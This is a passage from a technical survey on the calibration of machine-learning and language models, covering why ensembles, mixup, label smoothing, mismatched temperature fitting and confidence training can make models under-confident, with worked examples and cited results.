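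Other distillation results give little sign that this happens often. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), an image classifier trained with a weak teacher was barely more accurate than the teacher and kept its calibration. For the more usual pairing of a large teacher and a small student, *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) found that distillation almost always made the student more certain than ordinary training did. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) does report under-confidence in the low-confidence bins for small students of large teachers, but measures it against the teacher's predictions. The paper suggests that small students have trouble learning rare events, an explanation that doesn't involve an accuracy gain.

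### Averaging models that are each calibrated

An *ensemble* averages the probabilities of several models and chooses the option with the highest average. If every member is calibrated, the ensemble is usually under-confident. With two models, the argument has three steps:

1. The ensemble's confidence is the average of the probabilities that the two models give to its chosen answer.
2. Neither model gives that answer a higher probability than it gives its own favourite. The ensemble's confidence is therefore never above the average of the two models' confidences.
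3. For calibrated models, average confidence equals average accuracy. The ensemble's average confidence is therefore at most the two models' average accuracy.

If the ensemble is more accurate than its members, it must be under-confident by at least the difference in accuracy. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) proved an equivalent result for any number of models: if the members and the ensemble are all calibrated on average, the ensemble is no more accurate than the average member.

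In an invented example, a test has equal numbers of science and history questions, each with two options. Model 1 is right on 90% of science questions and 60% of history questions, while model 2 is right on 60% of science questions and 90% of history questions. Their errors are independent. Each model's confidence equals its accuracy on the subject, so both are calibrated, and each has an overall accuracy of 75%. The table shows the ensemble's results per 100 questions.

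| | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 58 | 54 | 93% | 0.75 | −18 points |
| Models disagree | 42 | 36 | 86% | 0.65 | −21 points |
| All questions | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.71 | −19 points |

When the models disagree, the ensemble follows the specialist, so its accuracy is 90%. Of the 19 points of under-confidence, 15 come from this gain in accuracy. The other 4 come from disagreements, where averaging the weaker model's confidence of 0.4 with the specialist's 0.9 gives 0.65.

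Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived a formula for the effect. They compare a model's actual Brier score with the score its own probabilities imply, so a negative difference means under-confidence. If two calibrated models give one of two options the probabilities p and q, averaging changes the difference from zero to

−½ · average of (p − q)²

Unless the models always give the same probabilities, this is negative. Forecasting researchers already knew that averaging spoils calibration. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora with proving this in 2004 for forecasts of continuous quantities, and *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that an average of calibrated probabilities is under-confident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the result to other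 scoring rules and finds that the under-confidence is twice the expected disagreement among the forecasts.

The effect is large in practice. Rahaman and Thiery trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and corrected them in different orders:

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single models, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Average of the uncorrected models | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Single models, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% |
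| Average of the corrected models | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average of the uncorrected models, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% |

Calibrating the members raised the ensemble's calibration error from 5.9% to 13.2%, which Rahaman and Thiery describe as extreme under-confidence. The gain in accuracy explains 7.6 of the 13.2 points, and lower confidence explains most of the rest. Even the uncorrected ensemble was probably somewhat under-confident. Its members' average confidence was at most 80.6%, and averaging their predictions can't raise that, so over-confidence could account for little of the ensemble's original error.

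In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) repeated the comparison on images, graphs, tables and news articles. On the images, giving each ensemble member its own temperature improved the members but made the ensemble worse, as before. Fitting one shared temperature to the ensemble's averaged output improved its ECE on three of the four tasks but could worsen it on the graphs.

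Ensembles share the first cause of under-confidence with naive alignment, because the members' accuracy limits the confidence of the more accurate ensemble. Disagreement lowers confidence further in both, but in ensembles it does so through averaging instead of a badly fitted temperature. Ensembles are also easier to correct, because a temperature fitted with labels after averaging can be below 1 and restore the lost confidence. The fitted temperature was always below 1 in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments.

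Other ways of combining models can cause over-confidence instead. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them raises confidence when the models agree. In the science and history example, multiplying and rescaling gives 0.93 when the models agree, which is exactly right because their errors are independent. But language models often make the same errors, and then multiplying can make confidence too high. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combines several language models using a statistical model that estimates how reliable each one is. The result had an average confidence of 0.991 but an accuracy of only 76.9%.

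### Corrections that add up

Some training methods lower confidence before anyone fits a temperature. *Mixup* trains a classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. On 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Rahaman and Thiery found that mixup and averaging together went too far:

| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One model without mixup | 63.7% | 20.7% |
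| One model with mixup | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of 30 models with mixup | 70.7% | 13.9% |
| The same combination, then one temperature | 69.9% | 3.3% |

Mixup removed most of the over-confidence, and it typically leaves models slightly under-confident. Averaging the models' predictions then lowered confidence further, when there was no over-confidence left to correct. The first few models caused most of the increase in calibration error. In a similar test, ECE rose from 7.3% with one model to 12.4% with four, but only to 13.9% with fifteen.

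*Label smoothing* has a similar effect, which one can calculate exactly. It replaces the target of 1 for the correct option with a slightly lower number and shares the remainder among all the options. With smoothing of strength ε and k options, a model that learns the targets perfectly reports

(1 − ε) · p + ε / k

for an option whose true probability is p. If ε is 0.1 and there are four options, an answer that is certainly right gets a confidence of 0.925, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.565. This resembles naive alignment in that the target itself is too low, but the shortfall comes from a number the developer chose, not from another model's accuracy.

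Either method can be combined safely with temperature scaling if the developer fits the temperature last, on the finished model. The temperature can then fall below 1 and undo an earlier overcorrection. The corrections add up only when one is chosen without accounting for the others, for example when a developer takes a temperature fitted to a model trained without mixup and applies it to a model trained with mixup.

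### A temperature from harder questions

A temperature fitted with correct labels can also overshoot if the questions used for fitting are harder than the ones the model later answers. Suppose a model answers hard and easy questions, each with two options. Its two logits differ by 3 on the hard questions, where it is right 60% of the time, and by 5 on the easy ones, where it is right 90% of the time.

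| | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Best temperature | Confidence at T = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 60% | 0.95 | 7.4 | 0.60 |
| Easy questions | 90% | 0.99 | 2.3 | 0.66 |

Fitting the temperature on hard questions gives a value of 7.4. Applying that value to easy questions makes the model under-confident by 24 points, whereas it was over-confident by only 9 points before.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) shows how such a mismatch could arise. Both models tested, Qwen and Jais, were less accurate in Arabic and needed higher temperatures there: 10.9 in Arabic against 8.7 in English for Qwen, and 5.7 against 3.4 for Jais. If an answer's logit is 10 above those of three equal alternatives, using Qwen's Arabic temperature in English would lower its confidence from 0.51 to 0.45. The two languages had different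 question sets, so language may not be the only reason the temperatures differed.

This case resembles the second cause, with hard questions in place of disagreement examples. Agreement-only fitting has the opposite mismatch because it fits on the easier questions.

### Training models to be cautious

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence, or to decline questions when it is unsure. This training does not necessarily make the model under-confident. If the reward is based on the Brier score, a model that is right with probability p gets the highest expected reward by reporting p. Under-confidence could still appear if the training questions were harder than those the model gets in use, as it can when a temperature is fitted on harder questions.

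A model can also refuse often without being under-confident. Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%, so a perfectly calibrated model would refuse a question it had an 80% chance of getting right. A user might find this too cautious, but the cause would be the penalty, not the model's confidence.

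*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error in stated confidence after on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own responses. Accuracy improved, but the models became severely over-confident. The paper attributes this to the teacher having information during training that the student doesn't have when it is used. This is the accuracy gap in reverse, because the student learns a level of confidence that suits a better-informed model.

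Their repair replaces the student's stated confidence in the training examples with its measured success rate over repeated attempts. This bases the target on the student's own accuracy, which naive alignment doesn't do, but it requires a way to check the attempts. It could overshoot if the measurements went out of date. If a student succeeded 60% of the time when measured and training then raised this to 75%, a stated confidence of 60% would be 15 points too low.

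### Under-confidence that no correction caused

Models can be under-confident on some questions even without a calibration method. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, so the models were over-confident by 9 points overall. But on science questions and reading comprehension, where they did well, all except the small Llama-3.1-8B were consistently under-confident.

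Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to separate difficulty from subject matter. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability.

| Margin allowed | Stated confidence | Actual probability | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
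| 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect* and find it in people too. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the actual probability rises by 82 points, but stated confidence rises by only 46. Michael and colleagues explain that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds too little to difficulty. The effect was much weaker in the five models sold as reasoning models, whose average confidence on LifeEval (53.5%) was close to their average score (54.2%). The six chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average score of 52.8%.

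This case shares only the under-confidence with naive alignment, since it involves no reference model and no fitted temperature. But a correction can make this kind of under-confidence worse. Lowering every stated confidence by 9 points would remove the overall over-confidence but increase the under-confidence on the easiest LifeEval questions from 11.5 points to 20.5. Bars above the diagonal on easy questions can therefore be blamed on a calibration method only if they were lower in the uncorrected model's diagram.
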